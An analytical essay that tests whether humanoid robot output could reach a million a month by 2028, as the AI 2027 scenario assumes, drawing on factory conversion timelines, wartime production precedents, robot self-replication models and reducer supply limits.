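Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a company could probably build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, while most Western countries would take two years or more. Even in China, 10 to 12 months is more common. American makers could save much of that time by converting car plants, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. But in the slowdown ending, production reaches a million robots a month about four and a half months after the special economic zones are announced, which is less than any of these build times.

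### New plants

The best precedent for a fast build is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months, from January to October 2019, until the plant was ready for production. According to Tesla (2020), by the end of that year the plant had made just under 1,000 cars fit for sale and had shown that it could make more than 3,000 a week if battery packs came from elsewhere. Its output for the year was about two days' production at that rate. A plant that opens ten months after a surge in demand therefore adds very little output in the first year after the surge.

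When Tesla built Shanghai, it also had a finished product and a working line to copy, which the first big humanoid plants won't have. It was already making about 80,000 Model 3s a quarter in California. Its engineers had learned a lot from that first line, and Shanghai cost about 65% less per car of capacity. Tesla then used lessons from Shanghai to install its next California line faster. Humanoid makers could expect similar savings on their second and third plants, but they would first need a design they were willing to freeze.

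Build time mostly delays growth in robot output and has less effect on how fast output grows afterwards. Until the first new plants open, output can grow only as far as existing ones allow. After that, companies can open many plants at once, provided they have enough builders, machinery and parts.

### Two American conversions

Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. They cite Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say went from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But they published in April 2026, four months after the last petrol cars left the line, so this must have been the planned time. The conversion is taking longer than that.

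Ford stopped building cars at its Louisville plant on 17 December 2025 (MarkLines, *Ford Escape, Lincoln Corsair production ends at Louisville Assembly*). By February the building was an empty shell (Newcomb, 2026, *Ford Fathom on Track*). In August Ford told reporters that the conversion was finished, then corrected itself and said it was still underway (Kothari, *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*). In November it was sending the plant its first battery cells, for prototypes (Ford, 2026). It plans to build the prototypes in the first quarter of 2027 and trucks for customers later that year. On that schedule, the first prototype will come 12 to 16 months after the last old car, and the first sale up to two years after it.

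Louisville may be a slow case, because Ford is replacing the single moving line with three lines that join near the end, a system it has never used before. Ford is also working to a commercial timetable, with no war or superhuman AI to speed it up. But it announced the project four months before it stopped production, so it had already done a good deal of planning by then.

Tesla's conversion in Fremont has been quicker so far. Tesla announced the start of Optimus production five and a half months after it stopped making the Model S and Model X, though the line was not yet complete. *Tesla to End Model X, S Production* (Moore, 2026) notes that Tesla converted only part of the factory. Production also started two or three months later than Musk had predicted in the spring, when EVwire reported a start date of late July or August. Fremont is the only large car-to-humanoid conversion anyone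 has tried, but it suggests that the first robots can come off a converted line within half a year.

### How much floor space and how many workers

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the plant could really make about 60% of its target, or 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. A million humanoids a month would then need

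12,000,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 133 million square feet

or 44 plants the size of Louisville. At Louisville's price of $2 billion each, converting that many would cost about $90 billion. No robot maker could pay this today, but in the slowdown ending OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion. There is also a precedent for expansion on this scale. During the Second World War, American factory space for aircraft engines alone grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet, according to Potter (2024), in *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years*.

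The figure of 0.09 robots per square foot a year is weak because it relies on RoboFab's target, and RoboFab has never made more than a small fraction of that. Denain and Rivière point out that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so their figure assumes that a humanoid takes up as much factory floor as a car. Tesla plans to use far less space per robot. In 2019 it listed the capacity of its Model S and Model X lines as 90,000 cars a year, and it now wants to make a million robots a year in the same space, or 11 robots for every car. At that ratio, a million robots a month would need about 11 million square feet, less than four times the floor area of the Louisville plant.

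*AI 2027* assumes one robot per car when it estimates that a tenth of America's car factories could make 100,000 robots a month. If Tesla's ratio is right, the same factories would have room to assemble about 1.1 million a month. But neither ratio comes from a humanoid plant running at full speed, and both leave out the floor space that suppliers need to make actuators and other parts.

Estimates of the workforce vary just as widely. Denain and Rivière's figures, scaled up to 12 million humanoids a year, imply about 48,000 workers to build the plants and 48,000 to 144,000 to run them. EVwire reports that Tesla's goal is 12,000 jobs for its million-a-year line, which scales to the top of that range. RoboFab's planned staff of 500 implies far more, around a million people. Denain and Rivière describe this only as "something above the automotive range" and expect large plants to need fewer workers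 per robot, which seems likely. Even a million workers would have a precedent. According to Potter, American airframe makers grew from 59,000 workers in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, and another 339,000 people built engines.

### Could car factories really make robots?

Todd's case for converting car factories compares robots and cars by weight. By that measure, a converted plant that was half as efficient as before could make about nine robots in place of each car. Tesla's planned ratio of 11 robots per car is close to that, which gives the method some support.

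Comparing by weight can be very misleading, however. According to *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years*, quoted in *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024), an aircraft before the war cost about 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car, largely because workers built each one in place by hand. If humanoids took that much more effort per kilogram than cars, making 12 million a year would use the equivalent of 21–28% of the world's car industry, rather than 1%. That is more than the whole American car industry, though still within the world's capacity. This comparison is pessimistic because mass production made aircraft cheaper too.

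A humanoid has far more precision moving parts per kilogram than a car. It has dozens of actuators, while an electric car usually has one to three drive motors. A car also has many small motors, such as those for windows and seats, but these don't need precision gearboxes. Several people who replied to Todd thought the extra joints would slow production considerably, because each one takes up machine time. Todd accepted that a factor of two for the added difficulty would be reasonable, but said it hardly changed an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of ten.

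Kokotajlo, replying in the same discussion of Todd's essay, doubts that the gap between cars and robots is large, because both contain batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and neither needs a clean room or exotic materials. The robot Kokotajlo has in mind could wear out after a year, stay plugged into the wall and do some tasks at half human speed, as long as it could replace a factory or construction worker. It would be much easier to make than a durable robot with human-like hands, although a fleet that wore out every year would need constant replacement.

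The best objection, from a reader of Todd's essay, is that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. Large car factories rely on several layers of suppliers, and a shortage at any layer can shut the plant. The reader also thinks robots are more like surgical robots and chip-making equipment than cars, because each one needs careful calibration, and expects scaling up to take 20 years. That estimate looks too pessimistic, because it assumes a machine with 240 independent movements, several times as many as most of today's humanoids have, and Chinese makers already build thousands of humanoids a month. But calibration could take up a lot of space. If every robot spent a full day on a test stand, producing a million a month would keep about 33,000 stands occupied around the clock.

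Much of the equipment in a car plant would be useless to a robot maker. Tesla's photographs of Shanghai show a press shop, a body shop, a paint shop and general assembly. Only general assembly resembles what a humanoid plant does. Robots don't need car-sized body presses, and the welding fixtures fit one model of car. Paint shops are especially expensive. Ford is spending $1 billion on a new one at another Kentucky plant (Revell, 2026, *Ford to invest $1B in Kentucky truck plant*), half the cost of the entire Louisville overhaul. Kokotajlo considers it an advantage that robots don't need a gigapress, the huge machine that casts large sections of a car body. This makes a new robot plant cheaper, but it also means that less of a car plant can be reused.

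A robot maker converting a car plant would keep the building, its power supply and loading docks, the transport links and a workforce used to assembly lines. Ford's Louisville plant kept little more than these even when it switched from one vehicle to another. Kothari reports that crews removed 25,000 tons of old machinery, and Ford describes the replacement equipment as all new and purpose-built. Keeping the staff saved time, because some of them spent months practising the new process at a development centre in Michigan while the plant was empty.

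So conversion mainly saves the time needed to get a permit and construct a building, which is a year or more in the United States and very little in China. The most useful car industry plants may be those that make gearboxes, bearings and motors, because their workers and machines already harden and grind steel. The German supplier Schaeffler is making this shift with its gearboxes for humanoids. Buying the factories would not be hard for a leading AI company. Alexander (2025) points out in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

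### What happened when demand jumped in the past

American aircraft production is the most often cited precedent. Between 1939 and 1944, yearly output rose 64-fold by weight and 70-fold by value, according to Potter. That is about six doublings in five years, or one every ten months. Industry still missed President Roosevelt's targets of 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943.

Kokotajlo's guess for humanoids, made in the discussion of Todd's essay, is more aggressive. Kokotajlo suggested that if people treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war, they could multiply output by about ten each year for a couple of years, even without superhuman AI. That means doubling output every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo based the rate on a brief look at combat aircraft production, which seemed to have grown tenfold in one to two years before slowing to a doubling each year. Todd replied that reaching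 a billion robots would take tenfold growth every year for five years, which was more than the wartime factories had managed.

The most famous of those factories was Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford applied car production methods to the B-24 heavy bomber. Its engineers divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by the Henry Ford museum. But the government kept changing the design, and each change required slow, expensive work on tools Ford had made for a fixed design. In 1943 critics called the plant "Will it Run". History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* also describes early progress as very slow.

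By March 1944, Ford's Willow Run plant was building a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. It finished its 6,000th that September and planned to speed up to 650 a month. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that the government then cut its order because the war in the Pacific needed the newer B-29, which other plants built. The same could easily happen to humanoid makers. Tesla's changes to Optimus are already slowing its production line, and a plant with expensive tools for one model may reach full speed just as buyers want the next.

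Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses Willow Run as a precedent for the scenario. The plant took three years to go from the government's request to producing a bomber an hour, with almost unlimited money, strong government support and Ford's experience. *AI 2027* suggests that superhuman AI could manage a similar transition in one year. Alexander is sceptical of the one-year figure, though only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

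For six cases, Denain and Rivière compare the factor by which output grew each year before and after a shock. The table also gives the doubling time each factor implies.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before → after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 → 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 → 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
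| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 → 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 → 4.65 | No growth | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 → 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 → 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |

Humanoid shipments have recently doubled about every six months, so even without any shock they are growing about as fast as American tank production did in World War II. If output grew at the tanks' rate from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would take three and a half years to double the 7.6 times needed to reach a million a month. At the rate of fighter aircraft production, it would take five years.

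Ukraine's production of FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, grew much faster than the table's worldwide figures suggest. It rose from a few thousand in 2022 to more than two million in 2024 and four million in 2025, according to *Industrial scaling*, a web page on the country's drone programme. Even if "a few thousand" means 5,000, output doubled 8.6 times in two years, which is more doublings than humanoids need to reach a million a month. The page is a weak source for exact numbers, but Denain and Rivière also put output above two million a year and say the industry began in artisan workshops.

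Drone production is probably the most encouraging precedent for a fast ramp-up. It grew quickly because drones are simple machines that makers could assemble without purpose-built factories. Small, cheap humanoids such as PrimeBOT's may share some of that advantage, but full-size ones depend on precision gearboxes that nobody yet makes in the necessary numbers.

### Why the precedents could mislead

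Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which an outside shock forced a rapid increase in the production of complex physical goods. They covered less similar cases, including satellites, new weight-loss drugs and Covid shortages, in separate notes. A search like this tends to find famous successes and can easily miss shocks that factories failed to meet.

The wartime growth rates may also be too high for a commercial boom, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would have some of that power, but a robot company would not, however many orders it had. Synthetic rubber grew fastest in the table partly because it started from almost nothing, which is also a reason to distrust the humanoid trend. Building the rubber industry still took four years, even with massive government funding.

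Other factors favour faster growth. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, so makers could raise more money and would have stronger reasons to fix each bottleneck. Wartime plants competed for labour and metal, and a country that put robots first could avoid some of this competition.

To apply the cases to robots, Denain and Rivière divide each growth multiplier after the shock by the one before it. For fighters this gives 2.8 ÷ 1.25, or about 2.2. They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which covers four of the six cases but excludes rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. They assume that humanoid output will be about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold each year. A shock would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring output to roughly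 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

This method works only if an industry that is already growing fast speeds up by the same factor as one that was standing still. At the top of the range, humanoid output would grow faster than output did in any of the six cases. If it instead grew as fast as those industries did after their shocks, it would rise in three years from 200,000 a year to about 1 million at the pace of artillery shells, 4.4 million at the pace of fighters and 18 million at the pace of American tanks. A million a month, or 12 million a year, is within that range but well above the middle.

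### What the world could reach by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's estimates for the end of 2030 combine the precedents with factory build times and part shortages. They consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, and 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories finish on schedule. Anything above 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands. The scenarios' 12 million a year falls between these last two ranges. Denain and Rivière's estimates are lower than the 10–30 million from the precedents alone because makers would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Going from 200,000 to 12 million takes 5.9 doublings. If nearly all of them had to happen in two years, output would have to double about every four months, faster than in any of the six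 cases.

The starting point now looks too low, though. If shipments kept doubling every six months from the third quarter of 2026, the industry would be making about 430,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching a million a month would then take 4.8 more doublings, or one every five months, which is close to the growth rate of synthetic rubber production. Makers might also have factories ready before the shock. Tesla's planned lines in California and Texas would have a combined capacity of 11 million robots a year. If both were finished by then, the first year's delay would mostly disappear, and the supply of parts would determine how fast production could grow.

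## Could AI and robots that build robots make output double faster?

AI and robots could probably make robot output double faster. But most published estimates of how fast robots could build more robots cluster around one doubling a year, which is slower than the scenarios require. Humanoid shipments already double about every six months with ordinary managers and workers. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* requires roughly one doubling a month in early 2028. Growth that fast would have to come mainly from AI getting more out of existing factories and workers.

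Denain and Rivière leave out AI direction and also mostly set aside robots that build robots. They expect robot labour to matter only after the first few waves of production, when many capable robots are at work. Robots could then shorten the build-up by constructing factories, making components and generating training data for better robots. Denain and Rivière's accompanying notes outline where this might start, and they call it an important topic for future analysis.

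The case for a faster ramp has four steps. AI designs better robots and production lines, directs the people who build them, and makes robots useful enough to attract almost unlimited money. Then the robots build factories and more robots. Each step should have measurable effects, and the first two could begin before robots are very useful.

### What AI could do with today's factories

Factory designers already use simulation. UBTech and Siemens made a digital copy of UBTech's Liuzhou plant to fix problems there instead of on the factory floor, Gasgoo reports. GM, Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz simulate whole plants in Nvidia's Omniverse software to look for improvements, according to Third Way's *are robots the new chatbots*. Neither account gives the time saved, so both are weak evidence that AI can shorten the time a plant takes to go from its first robot to full speed. Better evidence would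 be a plant that got there much faster than similar plants had.

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect the first large gains to come from AI that directs human workers. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would advise them as they worked, improve the process and coordinate many crews at once. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of the average worker and that better management could triple the output of the average firm. Output could double again if office workers switch to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. Multiplying the three gains gives twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

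Tenfold growth is a one-time gain of 3.3 doublings, less than half of the 7.6 needed to get from today's humanoid output to a million a month. The threefold gain from better management also looks optimistic for robot parts. It comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, which often have better machines and products too. A grinding machine that already runs day and night won't make three times as many gears under a better manager. To test the estimate, one could look for plants where output per worker jumped after AI took over the planning, without any new equipment.

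Other estimates of the speed-up are explicit guesses. Todd suggests that superintelligence could make the expansion 2–10 times faster than anything in history. When sharing the essay, he acknowledged that the researcher Carl Shulman had been making similar arguments for years. In the discussion under Todd's post, Kokotajlo guessed that humanoid output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. From the rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would take 14 doublings in twelve months, or one every 26 days.

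*AI 2027* assumes that AI makes factory conversion about five times faster than in the Second World War. The table applies several speed-ups to wartime growth in output to show how long humanoid production would take to rise from 43,000 a month to a million. Production would reach 43,000 a month in February 2028 if it kept doubling every six months.

| Speed-up over wartime growth | Starting from the pace of American tanks | Starting from the pace of American fighters |
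|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 37 months |
| 2 times | 13 months | 18 months |
| 5 times | 5 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 months | 4 months |

With a fivefold speed-up, the climb takes five to seven months, close to the four and a half months in the slowdown ending. The scenario's dates therefore fit its own assumption fairly well, and the dispute is about whether AI could speed up the whole supply chain that much. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought considered a sixfold cut in the doubling time of physical capital, from better workers and better-run firms together. They decided this was too aggressive, because it is hard to build new factories quickly, and used a factor of two to four instead.

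### When robots would attract unlimited money

A robot that could do a whole job would pay for itself quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour and earns back its price in six weeks. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects investors to respond by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would start up again.

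The robot in this example works as fast as a person. Today's robots are typically 3–10 times slower, according to Epoch AI. At those speeds, Binder's robot would still pay for itself in 4 to 14 months if it could do the entire job, so even slow robots could attract a lot of money. If customers reordered robots in large numbers because the first batch had saved them money, that would be a good sign that this step had begun.

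### A simple model of robots building robots

Robots have only just begun to help make other robots. At UBTech's Liuzhou plant, humanoids unstack, load and carry materials alongside human staff. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, describes the robots as assisting with manufacturing, testing and storage. Gasgoo lists only materials-handling jobs for the humanoids, so people and other machines presumably still do the precise assembly. The key measure of progress is the share of the work on each new robot that other robots do.

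A simple model shows how fast a stock of fully capable robots could grow. Let H be the hours of robot work needed to make one more robot and its share of the plant, and let h be the hours that each existing robot gives to this work every month. Then

monthly growth = h ÷ H

doubling time in months = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + h ÷ H)

Binder's figures give a rough value for H. If the whole $30,000 price of a robot ultimately pays for labour at $30 an hour, from the mine to the assembly line, the robot takes 1,000 hours to make. Building the plant also takes labour. According to figures Davidson and Hadshar use, American manufacturing has about $2 of physical capital for every $1 of value it adds in a year. If each robot needs enough plant to make one new robot a year, that plant costs about $60,000, or another 2,000 hours of labour, which brings H to about 3,000 hours.

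A robot that works at human speed for 20 hours a day provides about 600 hours a month. If it spends half of those hours making robots and plant, h is 300. The stock then grows by 300 ÷ 3,000, or 10%, a month and doubles every 7.3 months.

Wear slows this down. If each robot lasts one year, robots must spend an average of 83 hours each per month building replacements (1,000 ÷ 12). That leaves 217 hours for growth, and the doubling time rises to about ten months. If robots lasted less than 3.3 months, they couldn't replace themselves.

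Repairs could take up still more time. One reader of Todd's essay pointed out that technicians constantly fly in to service the automated plants of Monterrey, Mexico, and that a car running 20 hours a day would need about 22 times as much maintenance as an average American one. Todd replied that the essay assumes robots last only three years, and that robot repair shops would become as common as garages. In the model, the doubling time is eight months if robots last three years without major repairs, so they could multiply quickly even if they were far less durable than people.

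The small starting stock matters more. Suppose a software breakthrough made all of the roughly 57,000 humanoids shipped between the start of 2024 and September 2026 fully capable. If they spent half their time building more robots, they could make about 5,700 a month, slightly more than the whole industry ships now. But about 100,000 people working ordinary hours could supply the same labour, and robot makers could probably hire that many today if a shortage of workers were limiting production.

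Todd similarly argues in the discussion that early robots would add little because there are already many human workers, though robots could help keep plants running day and night. Robot labour would become important later, when hiring gets difficult. If each robot takes 3,000 hours of labour to build, making a million a month would require about 17 million full-time workers, or 10 million robots spending half their time on this work.

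### What happens if robots can't make one of the parts

Suppose robots can make everything except precision reducers. Present reducer production is enough for about 42,000 humanoids a month, and Chinese output was recently growing by about 73% a year. The table shows how long 57,000 fully capable robots would take, without human labour, to reach a million new robots a month. In the last column, world reducer supply grows at the Chinese rate.

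| Time that robots spend making robots and plant | Stock doubles every | Time to a million a month if robots can make every part | Time if reducers limit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.3 months | 4.5 years | 5.8 years |
| All | 3.8 months | 2 years | 5.8 years |
| All, and each robot takes half as much work | 2.1 months | 11 months | 5.8 years |

Once reducers run short, robot output can grow only as fast as reducer output, so making the robots faster or cheaper doesn't change the last column.

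AI could still shorten the 5.8 years by easing the gear shortage. It could design joints that use fewer scarce gears, find ways to form gears instead of grinding them, or teach robots to build and run the grinding machines. In the last case, robots could make reducers too, and H would rise only slightly. Superhuman AI should excel at redesign, so today's reducer growth is probably too pessimistic a guide to a world with such AI. Reducer makers would still need time to retool, and robot makers would need to check that the new joints last.

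### How the published estimates compare

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. The first starts from American manufacturing, which by the figures they use took about two years to add as much value as its physical capital was worth. If all that value went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They estimate that better AI management would shorten this to a year or less.

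Their second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average person. It does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, and a factory normally takes one or two years to build. This constraint raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human brainwork then lower it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first, and their overall conclusion is less precise, at a few years rather than months or decades.

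Binder reaches a similar answer with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Using American data on 402 industries, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy that reinvested as much as possible would double its output in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Robots and computer chips make up such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

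Both estimates match the yearly doubling in *AI 2027* for a self-sufficient zone economy. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder suggested Davidson and Hadshar's first method and both calculations rest on American data about how much capital industry needs.

Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that is already automated. Early in the transition, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Robot production would still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and Binder assumes neither superintelligence nor new technology. If Binder means tens of millions a year, that is close to or above a million a month.

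Robot output can grow faster than the overall economy because factories that make other products can switch to making robots. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a lack of new factories would limit growth only after robot makers had taken over all the existing ones they could. A million humanoids a month at $30,000 each would cost $360 billion a year, a very small share of world output. The fast scenarios depend much more on converting existing factories than on robots building more robots.

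Growth could accelerate later. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper with experience, which would double the growth rate after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If the first three doublings took a year each and the growth rate then doubled, the next three would take 18 months in total. Acceleration at that pace is too slow to help a build-up that has to finish within one year.

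The shortest estimated doubling times are for much smaller machines. For their last stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine tiny devices that copy themselves in days or weeks. They note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* One reader of Todd's essay calculated that small, clumsy robots with the skill of a human machinist could double every five weeks, because small machines work faster. If AI invented such machines first, today's supply of gearboxes would matter much less. But someone would still have to build and test the first ones, and none of these estimates covers how long that would take.

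### What economists doubt

Many economists expect much less from AI. Binder complains that they usually reject the premise, and cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP in a decade. Binder says that estimate more or less assumes AI stays as it was in 2023. In Epoch AI's *ai in 2040*, researchers who thought growth could reach 10% a year by 2035 joked that economists would call that figure insanely high and AI forecasters would call it insanely low. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years. But making a million robots a month would cost so little compared with the size of the world economy that it could happen without fast overall growth. These forecasts are therefore better evidence against a fully automated economy than against a sudden rise in robot production.

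A more relevant objection is that output can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input. Binder replies that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do that one. In the replication model, people would then spend 150 hours on each robot, so making a million robots a month would take about 870,000 workers, which seems possible.

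Finding the right people in the right places would be harder. In Asterisk's debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that the tasks robots can't do are scattered across the economy. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Binder's reply also applies only to shortages of labour. Extra workers can't replace a missing grinding machine, and grinding machines and the parts they make are the most likely limits on robot output.

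### Trials, machines and know-how

Even an AI that thought a thousand times faster would have to wait for physical tests, such as running a gear until it wears out. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that language models learned from an enormous stock of text, which robots don't have, and that a failed attempt costs far more with a robot than with a maths problem. Google once ran an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but closed it. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks that if there is no superintelligence boom by 2036, the most likely reason will be that AI excels at tests but still struggles to transfer skills from simulation to the real world.

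Faster AI can still help with physical trials. In Nvidia's ENPIRE project, AI agents wrote and improved control software for real robots, and larger teams of agents found good solutions sooner. Import AI (2026) reports that the robots often sat idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, so faster AI would have sped up the work. A large fleet of robots can also run thousands of trials at once, which helps with learning to grip a part but doesn't shorten the life test of a gearbox.

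In Patel's conversation, Kokotajlo expects AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI takes over AI research. Erdil is more cautious, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but thinks AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. If Erdil is right, robots will be useful for many simple tasks well before they can run a supply chain.

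Reducer makers would also have to wait for new grinding machines. AI could find idle machines, plan around delays and choose which orders to fill first, but it couldn't make hardened steel cool faster. These delays may not matter over five years, but they could easily use up the few months available in the scenarios.

Practical know-how is another scarce input. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, restarting production might take decades, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a generally capable AI could relearn much of it by trial and error.

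Lee's objection is weaker for robots than for the self-sufficient AI that he and Cotra are debating, because human experts would still be available during a build-up. They could wear cameras so that AI could learn how they adjust each machine and pass those lessons to every new plant. But their employers would have to consent, and a reducer maker has little reason to teach its most valuable skills to an AI company that might help its rivals. A large enough payment or a government order might change this, but negotiations would also take time.

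### Permits, politics and investors

Laws could delay a build-up even if every machine were ready. Binder replies that any place that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours, and that a country that allowed them would soon be far richer. Writing about rivalry with China in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that if full automation made an economy grow 50% a year instead of 25%, a country that delayed for more than a year would fall badly behind. He also thinks that a superintelligence would be persuasive enough to get the government support it wanted.

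Given these arguments, some government would probably permit a fast build-up eventually, but the scenarios require permission within weeks. So far, rivalry with China has led Washington to restrict new foreign robots, which makes an American build-up harder. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial race, even if they were behind in AI. China's fast factory construction and its lead in robot parts support this view.

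Alexander doesn't expect money to be a problem, since hardly anyone would turn down a chance to invest in a superintelligence. That seems right for the AI company, which could raise huge sums before it had built any robots. It is less obviously true for the makers of gears, screws and sensors, who would have to order machines many months before the robots had proved useful. Some of them have already expanded for a boom that ended. An AI company as rich as OpenBrain could pay for their new plants in advance, but to have enough parts by mid-2028, it would probably have to start paying before its AI had finished designing the robots.
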